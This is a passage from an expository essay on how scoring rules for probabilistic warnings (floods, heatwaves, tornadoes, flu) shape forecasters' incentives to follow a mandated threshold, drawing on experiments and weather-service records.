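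The bonuses led participants to report lower probabilities for likely events, as the theory predicts for risk-averse people, but the effect was smaller than predicted. With the larger bonus, participants still overstated the probability of events that were less than about 39% likely, although the theory predicts that they would understate the probability of every event.

The bets had a similar effect. Participants bet more on likely events but reported lower probabilities for them, so that they would earn more from the score if they lost the bet. In theory, a person who can bet at odds of k to 1 should report 1/(1 + k) over a range of beliefs and change only the size of the bet. At odds of four to one, that report is 20%. The participants' reports varied less than the control group's, but they were not constant.

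Risk aversion is probably not the whole explanation, because the bias was larger when the probabilities were harder to calculate, even though the payments were the same. But difficulty cannot explain why larger payments increased the bias, since every group faced the same events. The experiment had no warnings and no stake in a decision, so it doesn't test the formula t + b/w. It does suggest that people respond to outside incentives in roughly the predicted direction, even when nobody points those incentives out.

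Armantier and Treich conclude that stakes outside the laboratory are usually hidden and often much larger than the payment for a good forecast. Given the flat-fee results, they suggest considering unpaid reports. That would be risky if the forecaster has a stake in the warning, because without a score, only her conscience would stop her from reporting whatever serves her interest.

### When only rank counts

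A contest that only the best forecaster can win creates a different kind of stake. Witkowski (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, explains that a single prize often rewards more extreme reports, as it did when the river forecaster reported 10% to beat a rival who reported 15%. Such a contest can make the mandated warning threshold irrelevant.

Suppose the river forecaster and a rival both believe the chance of a flood on Thursday is 22%. Whoever has the lower threshold score for that day wins a prize, and a coin toss settles a tie. The rival obeys the directive and warns. If our forecaster also warns, they tie and she has a 50% chance of winning. If she stays silent, she wins if there is no flood, which gives her a 78% chance. She does better by staying silent whenever her belief is between 20% and 50%, so her effective threshold is 50%. The size of the penalties no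 longer affects her choice, because the prize goes to whoever was right.

In a longer contest, the effective threshold depends on the standings. A forecaster who is half a point behind on the last day should warn even if the chance of a flood is 5% and her rival is silent. If she stays silent too, she is certain to lose, but if she warns and a flood comes, her rival loses 0.8 points and she wins the prize.

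The agency can restore the incentive to obey by awarding the prize by lottery. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning could be 50% plus half the difference between the rival's threshold score and their own. If our forecaster stays silent on Thursday while her rival warns, her expected chance falls from 50% to 49%. However, the better forecaster may lose the lottery. Witkowski presents two contest designs that encourage honest reports. One always gives the most accurate forecaster a better chance than anyone else. The other becomes almost certain to pick the best forecaster as the number of events grows, but it encourages honesty only if information about one event doesn't change beliefs about the others, which would not be true of river levels on successive days.

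Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, find similar incentives on public forecasting sites. Tournaments on Metaculus paid only the top few places, and the company Good Judgment recruited its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of participants on its open site. They add that comparative scores discourage people from sharing information, which may be why most forecasts on that site came with blank comments. Withheld information could matter more for warnings than distorted probabilities do. If only the most accurate of the three centres that tracked asteroid 2024 YR4 could have kept its funding, each would have had a reason to hold back observations.

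## What if the warning prevents the event, or the outcome stays unknown for years?

The threshold score assumes that the chance of a flood is the same whether or not the forecaster warns. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy in 1956 and notes that most work on scoring rules still relies on it. The assumption is reasonable when a warning leads only to an evacuation, which does not change the chance of a flood, but it fails when a warning leads someone to prevent the event.

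Suppose the town builds a flood barrier, a crew closes it after every warning, and the agency counts a flood only when water enters the streets. Let p₀ be the chance of a flood without a warning and p₁ the chance with one. The directive now tells the forecaster to warn when p₀ is above t. Her expected penalty is t(1 − p₁) if she warns and (1 − t)p₀ if she stays silent, so warning is better when

(1 − t)p₀ > t(1 − p₁).

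If the barrier always works, p₁ is zero and every warning looks like a false alarm. Her effective threshold rises to t/(1 − t), which is 25% under the 20% rule. On Thursday, when she puts p₀ at 22%, her expected penalty is 0.2 if she warns and 0.176 if she stays silent, so silence gives her the better expected score even though the directive requires a warning.

If the barrier stops only a share e of floods, the effective threshold is t/(1 − et):

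| Mandated threshold | No floods prevented | Half prevented | All prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.005% | 1.01% |
| 20% | 20% | 22.2% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 66.7% | No warning ever pays |

Prevention hardly matters when the warning threshold is very low, because the penalty for a false alarm is tiny. But under a 50% rule, a forecaster whose warning is sure to prevent the event receives a penalty of 0.5 for warning and, on average, at most 0.5 for staying silent.

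### Days without a usable outcome

If the agency leaves warned days out of the record because a closed barrier hides what would have happened, it makes the incentives worse. The forecaster can still be penalized 0.8 for staying silent but never for warning, so she can guarantee a perfect record by warning every day.

Averaging over the remaining days does not help, because she could still lower her average by warning more often than the directive requires. If she followed the directive in the record of 1,000 days described earlier, she would have 900 silent days with 18 floods, for an average penalty of 0.016. If she also warned on the 100 days when the chance was 10%, she would have 800 silent days with 8 floods, and her average would fall to 0.008.

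Giving every warning the same penalty, whatever happens afterwards, solves this problem. If the agency sets the penalty at t(1 − t), or 0.16 under the 20% rule, warning and staying silent have the same expected penalty when p₀ equals t. The forecaster then does better by warning exactly when p₀ is above t, and nobody needs to know how well the barrier works.

The agency learns little from the days with warnings. The forecaster's penalty on those days is 0.16 whether she thought the chance of a flood was 22% or 90%, and the agency can't tell a month of needless warnings from a month of prevented floods. A forecaster on a dangerous river is also penalized more than an equally good one on a quiet river.

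### Forecasts that assume no action

Sometimes the agency can avoid the problem by scoring something that the warning does not affect. If the barrier does not change the water level upstream, a gauge there can show whether the streets would have flooded, and the agency can use the ordinary threshold score. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a general version of this approach, which calculates the value of the recommended action from an independently observed outcome, whether or not anyone follows the recommendation.

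Without such a gauge, the agency can ask for a *conditional forecast*, the chance of a flood if the barrier stays open. It scores this forecast if the barrier stays open and cancels it otherwise. If a figure above 20% closes the barrier automatically, the agency must again penalize cancelled forecasts, or the forecaster could avoid every penalty by publishing 21%. With the Brier score on open days and a penalty of 0.16 on closed days, she does best to publish her true belief when it is below 20%. When it is above 20%, any figure above 20% is equally good for her, and better than a lower one.

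Letting the mayor decide creates a different difficulty when he has information the forecaster lacks. Suppose that on days when the forecaster believes the chance of a flood is 22%, the mayor also gets a private report from a dam operator. On half of those days the report shows that the chance is really 40%, and on the other half it shows 4%. He closes the barrier on the 40% days and leaves it open on the 4% days. The agency therefore scores only the 4% days, and a forecaster who knows the mayor's habits gets the best expected score by publishing 4%. That figure correctly describes how often it floods when the mayor chooses to leave the barrier open, but the town needed to know how likely a flood would be if he left it open today.

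### Withholding the action at random

A lottery can separate those two questions. After the forecaster publishes her figure, the agency leaves the barrier open with some probability d, even if the figure calls for closing it. When the barrier stays open, the agency scores her forecast and divides the penalty by d. If B is her expected Brier score for a day with an open barrier, her overall expected penalty is

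d × (B/d) = B.

Her report can still change d, but d no longer affects her expected penalty, so she does best to publish p₀. The mayor's private information does no harm either, because the lottery, not the mayor, picks the days that count toward her penalty.

This works only if d is above zero. When an action has no chance of being taken, nobody ever tests the forecast for it. For example, the town may have to choose between two levee repairs. Plan A would leave a 30% chance of a flood and plan B a 95% chance. The town asks the forecaster about both, picks the plan with the lower figure, and scores only that forecast. Under the Brier score, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.21 for plan A and 0.0475 for plan B, because plan B's outcome is easier to predict. She can therefore lower her expected penalty by claiming that plan A has a 99% chance of a flood, since the town will then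 pick plan B and never test that claim.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all actions alike can fully remove this problem if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best. Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues showed that forecasters can have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives the general formula, where the expected score is a sum over actions. The report affects both the chance of each action and the score that follows it, and dividing the score by the chance of the action cancels the first effect.

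A lottery that withholds warnings would do unacceptable harm if used for disasters. If the agency withheld 5% of the warnings in the 1,000-day record, it would leave the barrier open on about five dangerous days, and two or three floods would reach the town without warning. Reducing d would protect more people but make the payments more variable. With d at 5% and a weight of $10,000 per point, a forecaster who published an honest forecast of 22% would lose about $122,000 if the barrier stayed open and the river flooded. With d at 1%, she would lose over $600,000. The agency could reasonably use such a lottery for text-message reminders about sandbags, where a missed message does little harm.

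Using several forecasters can sometimes replace the lottery. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), the forecasters report simultaneously, so each is uncertain what the others will say and what decision will follow. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty makes the lottery unnecessary, even though a fixed rule determines the decision from the reports.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes scoring each forecaster relative to the others, so that one's gain is another's loss, and choosing the action with the most favourable forecast from anyone. In the levee example, an honest rival would report 30% for plan A, so the town would choose it. The forecaster who claimed 99% would then have an expected penalty of 0.686, against the rival's 0.21. The method provably selects the best action in equilibrium, when no forecaster can gain by changing only her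 own report. In practice, relying on the most favourable forecast seems risky, because one sincere but overconfident forecaster could lead the town to choose plan B.

### A share in the result

The agency may need only good advice about the barrier, without the probabilities behind it. Chen and colleagues showed that asking a single expert to recommend an action can work without the decision maker ever choosing at random. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, identifies which payments lead an expert to recommend the best action and predict its results honestly. Their answer is to give or sell the expert shares in the decision maker's results.

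Suppose that closing the barrier costs the town $200,000 and always works, while a flood costs $1 million. If the forecaster bears 1% of the town's costs, a warning costs her $2,000. On Monday she thinks the chance of a flood is 15%, so the expected cost to her of staying silent is $1,500. On Thursday she thinks it is 22%, which raises that cost to $2,200. She therefore warns only on Thursday, as the 20% rule requires.

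Earlier calculations, for warnings that don't affect the flood, could use regret in place of money spent because the difference between the two depended only on the outcome. Here the forecaster's choice affects the outcome, so that substitution changes her incentives. If the barrier stopped only half the floods, the share would also reward her for warning only above 40%, because a warning at a lower probability would cost the town more than it saved. That threshold differs from the directive's, though it may be better advice.

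The agency can learn more by selling the shares at a range of prices. Let the town's result be worth 1 if there is neither a flood nor a closure, 0.8 if the crew closes the barrier, and 0 if there is a flood. The agency sells small slices of one share at prices that rise steadily from 0 to 1. If the forecaster buys a fraction q, she pays q²/2 in total. With an expected result of V, she expects to earn

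qV − q²/2,

which is highest when q equals V. Her purchase therefore reveals V, and her expected profit of V²/2 gives her a reason to recommend the action with the best expected result. On Monday she recommends leaving the barrier open, buys 0.85 and expects a profit of 0.361, against 0.32 if the crew closes it. On Thursday she recommends closing it, because that gives her 0.32, against 0.304 for leaving it open.

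The method gives up information about the danger. When she buys 0.8 on Thursday, the town learns only that closing the barrier is worth 0.8. She has no reason to reveal the 22%. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from the recommendation itself, this kind of payment can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the recommended action's consequences, namely their expected value. A certain moderate loss and a small chance of a catastrophe can have the same expected value, and the payment can't make the expert say which one the town faces.

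Adding the Brier score to recover the forecaster's probability would distort her recommendation. On Monday, her forecast for an open barrier has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1275, which would reduce her expected profit from 0.361 to 0.234. Closing the barrier makes a flood impossible, so she could forecast perfectly and keep the full 0.32. She would therefore recommend an unnecessary closure. Adding a probability score to a decision score is safe only when the decision doesn't affect the outcome.

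Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their results to several experts, provided that no expert may sell shares short, because an expert who profits from a bad result has a reason to give bad advice. The approach is also limited in practice, because the town has to put a price on every kind of harm and a forecaster can bear only a very small fraction of the losses from a catastrophe.

### Predictions that influence their own outcome

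A published probability can change an outcome without any official decision, as when customers read that their bank may fail. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study this problem for human experts and for AI systems that only make predictions in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They call a prediction a *fixed point* if it matches what the expert believes after she publishes it. If f(x) is the chance of the event after she publishes x, honesty in this sense requires f(x) = x.

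Sometimes no single probability is accurate once it is issued. On Thursday, a forecast above 20% closes the automatic barrier and makes a flood impossible, while a forecast of 20% or less leaves the chance of a flood at 22%. The town therefore needs two probabilities, one with the barrier open and one with it closed.

Used alone, the Brier score also encourages the forecaster to warn too readily, the opposite of the threshold score's incentive. If she reports just over 20%, the barrier closes and her penalty is just over 0.04. An honest 15% on Monday has an expected penalty of 0.1275, so she does better by triggering the barrier. Her effective threshold for warning is about 4%, compared with 25% under the threshold score.

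Smaller reactions also distort forecasts. Suppose residents take more precautions as the published figure rises, so that the chance of a flood becomes f(x) = 0.24 − 0.2x. The honest figure is 20%. But a higher figure makes a flood less likely and therefore easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected Brier score is best when she prints 24%, which lowers the chance to 19%. More generally, if each extra point in the published figure changes the chance of the event by α points, her best report (unless it is 0% or 100%) satisfies

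f(x) − x = α(½ − x).

The error grows with her influence and with the distance of her report from 50%. Here α is −0.2, so she exaggerates.

The paper's bank example shows that a prediction can also help cause the harm. The chance of a run on the bank depends on the published figure, and 10%, 60% and 90% are fixed points, meaning that publishing any one of them makes it the actual chance. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.09. The forecaster does better by announcing that a run is certain, which raises its chance to 94.6% by the example's formula and lowers her expected penalty to 0.054.

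Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score fails in some cases of this kind, even when only one fixed point exists and the prediction's influence is limited. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring prediction and the true probabilities (the square root of the sum of squared differences) was 0.10. These were toy models, so the result is weak evidence of how large the errors would be for real forecasts.

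For yes-or-no events, they show that a score can be designed to make the error as small as desired if the prediction's influence has a known limit. The penalties then have to vary enormously with the probability. In their illustration, an expert might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction within the limit.

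*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no predictions and finds a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing what the forecaster optimizes. She can take the current chance of a flood as given, publish it, see how the town reacts, and revise. In the example with precautions, a forecast starting at 24% would move to 19.2%, then 20.2%, then almost exactly 20%. Prediction markets can get close to a fixed point in a similar way if each trader has little influence on the price. But if a warning triggers an irreversible evacuation, the town may have no time for a second round.

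### Scoring before the event happens

Suppose the agency asks when an old dam upstream will fail, which it may not learn for decades. It could score only the forecasts for dams that have already failed and wait for the rest, but this favours forecasters who predict failure too early. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows this with 10,000 simulated products that lasted six months on average. After four months, about 21% had failed. On those failures alone, a forecaster who systematically predicted early failure scored 0.237 (lower is better), against 0.315 for a forecaster who had the same information and used it correctly.

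Their alternative is to treat "not yet" as an outcome. For each date up to a cut-off, the agency calculates a Brier score by comparing the forecast probability that the event would happen by then with whether it did. The agency adds up these scores to get a provisional evaluation, which it can extend as time passes.

For example, one forecaster gives the dam a 1%, 2% and 3% chance of failing within one, two and three years, and another gives it 10%, 20% and 30%. If the dam is still standing after three years, their penalties are 0.0014 and 0.14. If it fails during the second year, their penalties are 1.90 and 1.14. Neither forecaster can expect to lower their penalty by overstating or understating any of these probabilities.

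In the simulation, this method ranked the well-informed forecaster above the pessimist at both six months (0.232 against 0.275) and twelve months (0.479 against 0.558). Other rankings changed with the cut-off. For example, a forecaster who had good information but was too optimistic beat a less informed, unbiased one at six months but narrowly lost at twelve.

Taggart and colleagues also applied the method to two Australian systems for forecasting when a river will first reach flood level. Each forecast covered seven days, and for more than 81% of the 665 times forecasts were issued, the river did not reach even the minor flood level in that period. The two systems' average penalties for minor floods were 3.29 and 3.74 hours, which was still a statistically significant difference.

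If a forecaster's median estimate is that the dam will last eight years, the agency can treat this after five years as a forecast of "more than five years". It can't do the same for an average, because two forecasters may agree on every probability in the first five years but have different averages if they disagree about what happens later. Taggart and colleagues prove that no score based only on what has happened by the cut-off can give forecasters a strict incentive to report their true averages.

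Even when forecasters report the full set of probabilities, the provisional score doesn't reward them for honesty about dates after the cut-off. If two forecasters both give the dam a 1% chance of failing this year, but one gives it 5% over twenty years and the other 60%, they will have the same score next January. A directive to warn when the twenty-year probability is at least 20% would require a warning from the second forecaster, but the agency could not yet use the provisional score to determine which of them was more accurate.

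### More frequent events as a substitute

The agency can get results sooner by scoring a related event that happens more often, known as a *proxy*. For a dam, this might be a leak above a set rate. For the river, it might be a peak above four metres when the danger begins at six. If the proxy occurs before anyone acts on the warning, scoring it can also avoid the problem of warnings that prevent the event. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes proxies as a way to avoid random decisions.

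The proxy score rewards honesty about the proxy, but someone still has to estimate how likely the disaster is if the proxy event occurs. Suppose the river has passed six metres a tenth of the times it passed four. The forecaster gives a 60% chance of passing four metres, and the agency converts this into a 6% chance of passing six. But the ground is saturated this year, so she thinks the fraction will be three tenths, which makes the chance 18%. Under a directive to warn at 10%, the town should receive a warning, but the proxy score gives her no incentive to mention the saturated ground.

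Proxies are most useful when their link to the disaster is stable and the agency has tested it on past disasters. For an event that has never happened, the link is itself an untested forecast. A good record of forecasting leaks still shows that a forecaster understands leaks, which is probably better evidence than no record.

### Scoring against other forecasters' answers

Karger and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring* in 2021 for questions that may never have an observable answer. The agency divides forecasters into groups and scores each forecaster on how closely she predicts another group's forecast. If she expects that group to look for the truth with the same information she has, her best estimate of the truth is also her best prediction of their forecast.

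The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes two studies by Karger and colleagues. The first randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary proper scoring or a condition that relied on introspection. Forecasts under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those under introspection and slightly, but not significantly, less accurate than those under proper scoring. The two scored groups spent about the same time on the questions and consulted a similar number of sources.

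This is encouraging, since the method seems to have motivated people about as well as scoring against the truth did. But according to the review, the first study's design was closer to scoring against a proxy than to reciprocal scoring. The second study did use reciprocal scoring, but on a question whose answer nobody could observe, so it shows how to run the method but not whether the answers were right.

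The method's main weakness, which is serious for warnings, is that it can reward a forecaster for ignoring information the other group lacks. Suppose a forecaster has found a crack in the dam and believes the chance of failure is 30%, but she expects the other group, which has not heard about the crack, to say 10%. She does best to say 10% as well, so if warnings are issued at 20%, the town gets none. Forecasters could also coordinate on an easy answer, such as the long-run rate of dam failures, without looking at the dam.

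Including the real outcome in the score reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If the agency weights the Brier score and the squared distance from the other group's answer equally, the forecaster can expect to score best by reporting exactly 20%, halfway between the two figures, which still doesn't trigger a warning. She would do better to tell the other group about the crack before they answer. If the agency allows this and the group believes her, their answer should move towards 30%, and she can then report what she believes without losing points.

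## Do forecasters scored this way follow the directive?

A direct test would give forecasters a mandated threshold, pay them by the threshold score, and compare their warnings with the probabilities they believed. The existing evidence is less direct. Weather services record what forecasters published and what happened, but not what the forecasters believed. Laboratory experiments can control what participants believe, but participants usually report probabilities instead of issuing warnings.

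### Rainfall warnings in New South Wales

Taggart and colleagues compared two sets of rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales over two years from April 2019. Meteorologists at the Bureau of Meteorology edited the official forecasts by hand, while the automated forecasts combined the output of several computer models. The researchers turned both sets into warnings for more than 50 mm and more than 100 mm of rain in a day, using a 25% probability threshold and giving the 100 mm boundary four times the weight of the 50 mm boundary. The warning service was hypothetical, so the meteorologists had no reason to adjust their probabilities to suit the score.

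The 78,713 forecasts issued one day ahead produced these counts:

| Boundary | Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | Official | 346 | 178 | 531 |
| 50 mm | Automated | 228 | 296 | 205 |
| 100 mm | Official | 65 | 49 | 154 |
| 100 mm | Automated | 27 | 87 | 21 |

The average penalty was 0.00721 for the official forecasts and 0.00705 for the automated ones. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for both.) Never warning would have given an average penalty of 0.00934. The difference between the two systems is not statistically significant, but misses accounted for 87% of the automated forecasts' penalty and 49% of the official forecasts' penalty.

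Taggart and colleagues then kept the penalties fixed and varied the published probability that triggered a warning. The official forecasts scored best with a trigger of 34%, and the automated ones with a trigger of 16%. At the mandated 25%, the official forecasts therefore warned too readily and the automated ones too rarely. Switching to these triggers improved the official score by 7% and the automated score by 3%. The improvement for the official forecasts was statistically significant, but it would probably be smaller in a new year, because Taggart and colleagues chose the 34% trigger using the same two years of data they tested it on.

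These data cannot separate hedging from honest error. A meteorologist who sincerely overestimates the chance of heavy rain would leave the same record as one who believes 18% but publishes 26% to avoid blame for a miss. The automated system had no motives, yet its best trigger was also nine percentage points away from the mandated threshold, so a bias of that size is poor evidence of hedging.

### Working out an unstated threshold

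If a service has never stated its threshold, an analyst can try to infer it from past hits (h), misses (m) and false alarms (f). The obvious method assumes that the two kinds of mistake add up to the same total penalty, which gives

t = m / (m + f).

That assumption already failed for the river forecaster under the 20% rule, because the threshold depends only on what she does on borderline days, while the totals include every day. Under a 50% rule, she would have warned only on the 40 days when she put the chance of a flood at 80%, with 33 misses and 8 false alarms. The formula would put her threshold at 33/41, or about 80%, although all 33 misses would have come on days when she put the chance at 25% or less.

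Signal detection theory offers a better estimate. It assumes that the forecaster combines her evidence into a single number and warns when the number is above a cut-off. The number follows one bell curve on quiet days and another, equally wide but centred on a higher value, on flood days. Her hit rate is the share of the flood-day curve above the cut-off, and the share of quiet days with a false alarm is the same thing for the quiet-day curve. From these two shares, the analyst can calculate the height of each curve at the cut-off. On a borderline day, the odds of a flood are

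(height of flood-day curve / height of quiet-day curve) × (flood days / quiet days).

For the forecaster with the 50% rule, the heights are 0.399 and 0.023, and there were 65 flood days and 935 quiet ones. The odds are about 1.19 to 1, which puts her threshold at 54%.

The two methods also disagree about the warnings for 50 mm of rain in New South Wales:

| Forecast | From misses and false alarms | From signal detection |
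|---|---|---|
| Official | 25% | 11% |
| Automated | 59% | 25% |

Simulations by Taggart and colleagues suggest that signal detection underestimates the threshold by 5 to 10 percentage points for events this rare. Correcting for this gives a threshold of about 16–21% for the official forecasts and about 30–35% for the automated ones. This fits the earlier finding that the official forecasts warned too readily and the automated ones too rarely. The simpler formula gives exactly the mandated 25% for the official forecasts, so an auditor who relied on it would have concluded that they followed the directive.

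Some rules are not based on a coherent judgement about harm. In *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, Economou, Stephenson and colleagues examined a tool that suggested warning colours to Met Office forecasters. Its designers had not stated how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. Economou and colleagues concluded that no set of losses would make the tool's rule the best choice. An analyst could still calculate an effective threshold for such a tool, but should not treat it as the Met Office's view of the relative harm of misses and false alarms.

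### Heatwave warnings under a 50% directive

The stated directive of Australia's heatwave service is to forecast the highest category that has more than a 50% chance of being reached or exceeded. Loveday and Carroll (2024), in *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts*, scored the service's forecasts for 90 districts over the four heatwave seasons from 2020–21 to 2023–24. They gave the boundary between no warning and a severe heatwave twice the weight of the boundary between severe and extreme.

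Across the country, only forecasts made on the day itself or one or two days ahead did better than never warning. Part of that success was easy, because the heat index covers three days and a same-day forecast already includes observations for two of them. Six days ahead, the forecasts were not significantly better in any district than never warning.

Most of the penalties on forecasts made one to six days ahead came from forecasting too much heat. By the day itself, forecasters had dropped 42% of the severe or extreme heatwaves they had predicted two days ahead. Between two days and one day ahead, they cancelled 829 heatwave forecasts and added 160. Well-calibrated forecasters who warn of an uncommon event at a 50% threshold should have more misses than false alarms, so having so many more cancellations than additions strongly suggests a bias.

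Loveday and Carroll suspect that the bias arose because the Bureau calibrated its temperature forecasts against one map of past temperatures but used another to judge heatwaves. They do not attribute it to disobedience. The meteorologists who edited the temperatures also had to choose between aiming for the most accurate temperature at weather stations and aiming for the most accurate heatwave category, because the best figures for one were not always the best for the other.

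To correct the bias, Loveday and Carroll used the first three seasons to estimate the median heat that followed each level of forecast heat. They then adjusted the forecasts for the fourth season, which didn't require any meteorologist to behave differently. The adjustment improved the scores from one to six days ahead, and the improvement was significant from two days onwards. The corrected forecasts scored better than never warning at every lead time except six days, and the corrected six-day forecasts scored better than the uncorrected two-day ones.

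A forecaster can follow a rule at every location and still break it for the district. The service bases each district's category on the heat level reached across at least 9.5% of its area. In another simulation by Loveday and Carroll, the forecaster knew everything except random local fluctuations and forecast the correct median at each of 400 points. The fluctuations made the hottest tenth of the district hotter than those medians implied, so her district forecasts were usually too low. Her average penalty was 0.358, and the same kind of correction reduced it to 0.019. An agency that scores district warnings should therefore ask for a probability for the district as a whole.

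### What changed when meteorologists could see their results

*The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets Bureau staff compare official forecasts, automated forecasts and observations. The Bureau started developing Jive in 2015 and made it operational in 2022. It has mainly covered public forecasts, with heatwave warnings as an exception.

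Some of the reported changes were large. During the 2016 dry season, meteorologists in the Northern Territory edited the automated temperature forecasts and unknowingly made them worse. After seeing the results, they mostly left the temperatures alone, and in later seasons the short-range forecasts were as accurate as those issued more than a day closer to the event had previously been. Elsewhere, meteorologists found that the automated chances of rain were too low and used Jive to work out a correction. This improved the Brier score as much as issuing the forecasts half a day to a day later would have.

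Jive also showed that the directive for wind forecasts was unclear. The automated forecasts gave the median wind speed at a particular moment, while meteorologists forecast something closer to the peak within the hour, which was more useful for wind warnings. The Bureau had not said which it wanted, so neither was wrong. It now issues a separate forecast for each.

In another case, the meteorologists believed that their edits improved forecasts of extreme heat, but the usual squared-error score showed almost no benefit. A score that concentrated on temperatures above each station's 97th percentile showed that, in the summer of 2019–20, the official forecasts of extreme heat were significantly better than the automated ones from one to three days ahead. If the meteorologists had been judged by squared error alone, they would have had little reason to keep making those edits.

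The Jive cases are mostly before-and-after accounts by Bureau staff, without a control group. They suggest that feedback can correct mistakes that forecasters don't know they are making. Nothing indicates that anyone gained from the original mistakes, so the cases are weak evidence about forecasters who have a reason to depart from a directive.

### American tornado warnings after 2011

The US National Weather Service has goals for its hit rate, its false alarm ratio and the time between a warning and the tornado. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) used signal detection theory to study whether forecasters changed their warning threshold between 1986 and 2016.

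Forecasters warned of about 66% of tornadoes in advance from 2008 to 2011, but only about 51% from 2013 to 2016. The false alarm ratio also fell, from about 0.75, whereas a decline in skill alone should have raised it. Brooks and Correia found that skill had stayed roughly constant and the threshold for warning had risen. They link the higher threshold to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the Joplin, Missouri, tornado.

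The signal detection formula gives a rough idea of how far the threshold moved. A hit rate of 0.65 with a false alarm ratio of 0.75 corresponds to an effective threshold of about 12%. If skill stays the same and the hit rate falls to 0.5, the threshold rises to about 18%. These percentages depend heavily on Brooks and Correia's assumption that a tornado occurred in one in ten of the situations where forecasters considered a warning. They admit that this fraction is arbitrary, but the threshold rises whatever its value.

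The default length of a warning also fell in 2012, from 45 to 30 minutes, which by itself could have lowered the hit rate. The average advance notice for tornadoes warned of beforehand dropped from 18.8 minutes over 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes over 2012–16. Brooks and Correia consider the higher threshold the more important factor. They note that severe thunderstorm warnings, which had no similar campaign against false alarms, showed little or no change in 2012. They also estimate that differences in tornado strength explain less than a tenth of the fall in the hit rate.

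In a regional analysis, *NWS Tornado Warnings* (2019), Kennedy, Brooks and Correia also found significant falls in both measures from 2012, though two of the three also worked on the other study and the records overlap.

The evaluation method for tornado warnings had not changed since 2007, so forecasters seem to have responded quickly to what their organisation and the public wanted, without a new score. If an agency introduces a threshold score but still criticizes every false alarm, the criticism will probably affect its forecasters too.

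### Did flu forecasters exploit an improper score?

FluSight, a forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used a score that rewarded misreporting. For example, teams gave a probability for each week in which the flu season might peak. The score was the logarithm of the total probability given to the correct week and the weeks just before and after it. For the level of flu activity, the total included the five values on either side of the correct one.

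Bracher (2021), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, explains how a team could take advantage of this. Suppose the team thinks that weeks 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely and no other week is possible. If it reports this belief, its expected penalty is 0.27. If it claims to be certain of week 4, it gets full credit whichever of the three weeks is correct, so its penalty is zero.

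To exploit the score, Bracher then altered the national forecasts that a Los Alamos team had submitted in 2016–17. The average penalty fell for all seven quantities in the contest, including from 0.30 to 0.19 for flu activity one week ahead. Many of the altered forecasts had spikes and gaps, with no probability on some values between two likely ones, which would have made them almost useless to health officials.

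The Los Alamos team evidently did not exploit the score fully, since its submitted forecasts could have scored much better. Bracher strongly doubts that any team exploited the score consciously, but he warns that teams often adjust their models to improve a particular score and could exploit its faults without realizing it. His analysis covers one team in one season, so it cannot rule out milder distortions by others. But it shows that an incentive to misreport can exist for years without producing obvious misreporting.

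### When explaining the payment makes reports worse

A proper score can also fail to produce honest reports. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized scoring rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. This rule is the prize lottery for forecasters who dislike risk, usually with the Brier score in place of the threshold score. *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, which introduced the method, reported experiments in which the rule brought predictions closer to the true probabilities.

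Danz and colleagues asked participants to report a probability that the experimenters had already told them, so any other answer was false. They varied how much participants learned about the payment. Clear information about the incentives made false reports more common, and the false reports tended towards 50%. In the working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), more than 40% of reports were false when participants had this information, and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful.

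One possible reason is that the payments make a false report look worthwhile. On Monday, the river forecaster believes that the chance of a flood is 15%. If she reports 25% instead, her chance of the prize rises by 16 percentage points if the river floods and falls by 4 points if it doesn't. Because a flood is unlikely, the false report lowers her chance of the prize on average, but only by one point. Yet if warnings are issued automatically at 20%, her report would trigger a needless one.

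Danz and colleagues also let people choose among the sets of prize chances without asking them for a probability. Most did not choose the set that theory predicts. A forecaster paid by lottery under the threshold score makes the same kind of choice. She has only two sets to compare, which may make the choice easier, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. The reanalysis makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it did not test new participants. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon later compared the binarized rule and another complex payment method with simple unpaid questions online. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study,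 the complex methods did not always produce better data.

An agency might withhold the formula and tell forecasters only that following the directive gives them the best expected score. That could work for a short experiment, but professional forecasters who see their scores every month would soon work out the penalties. It seems better to explain the formula with worked examples and test whether forecasters understand it.

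### The experiment still to be done

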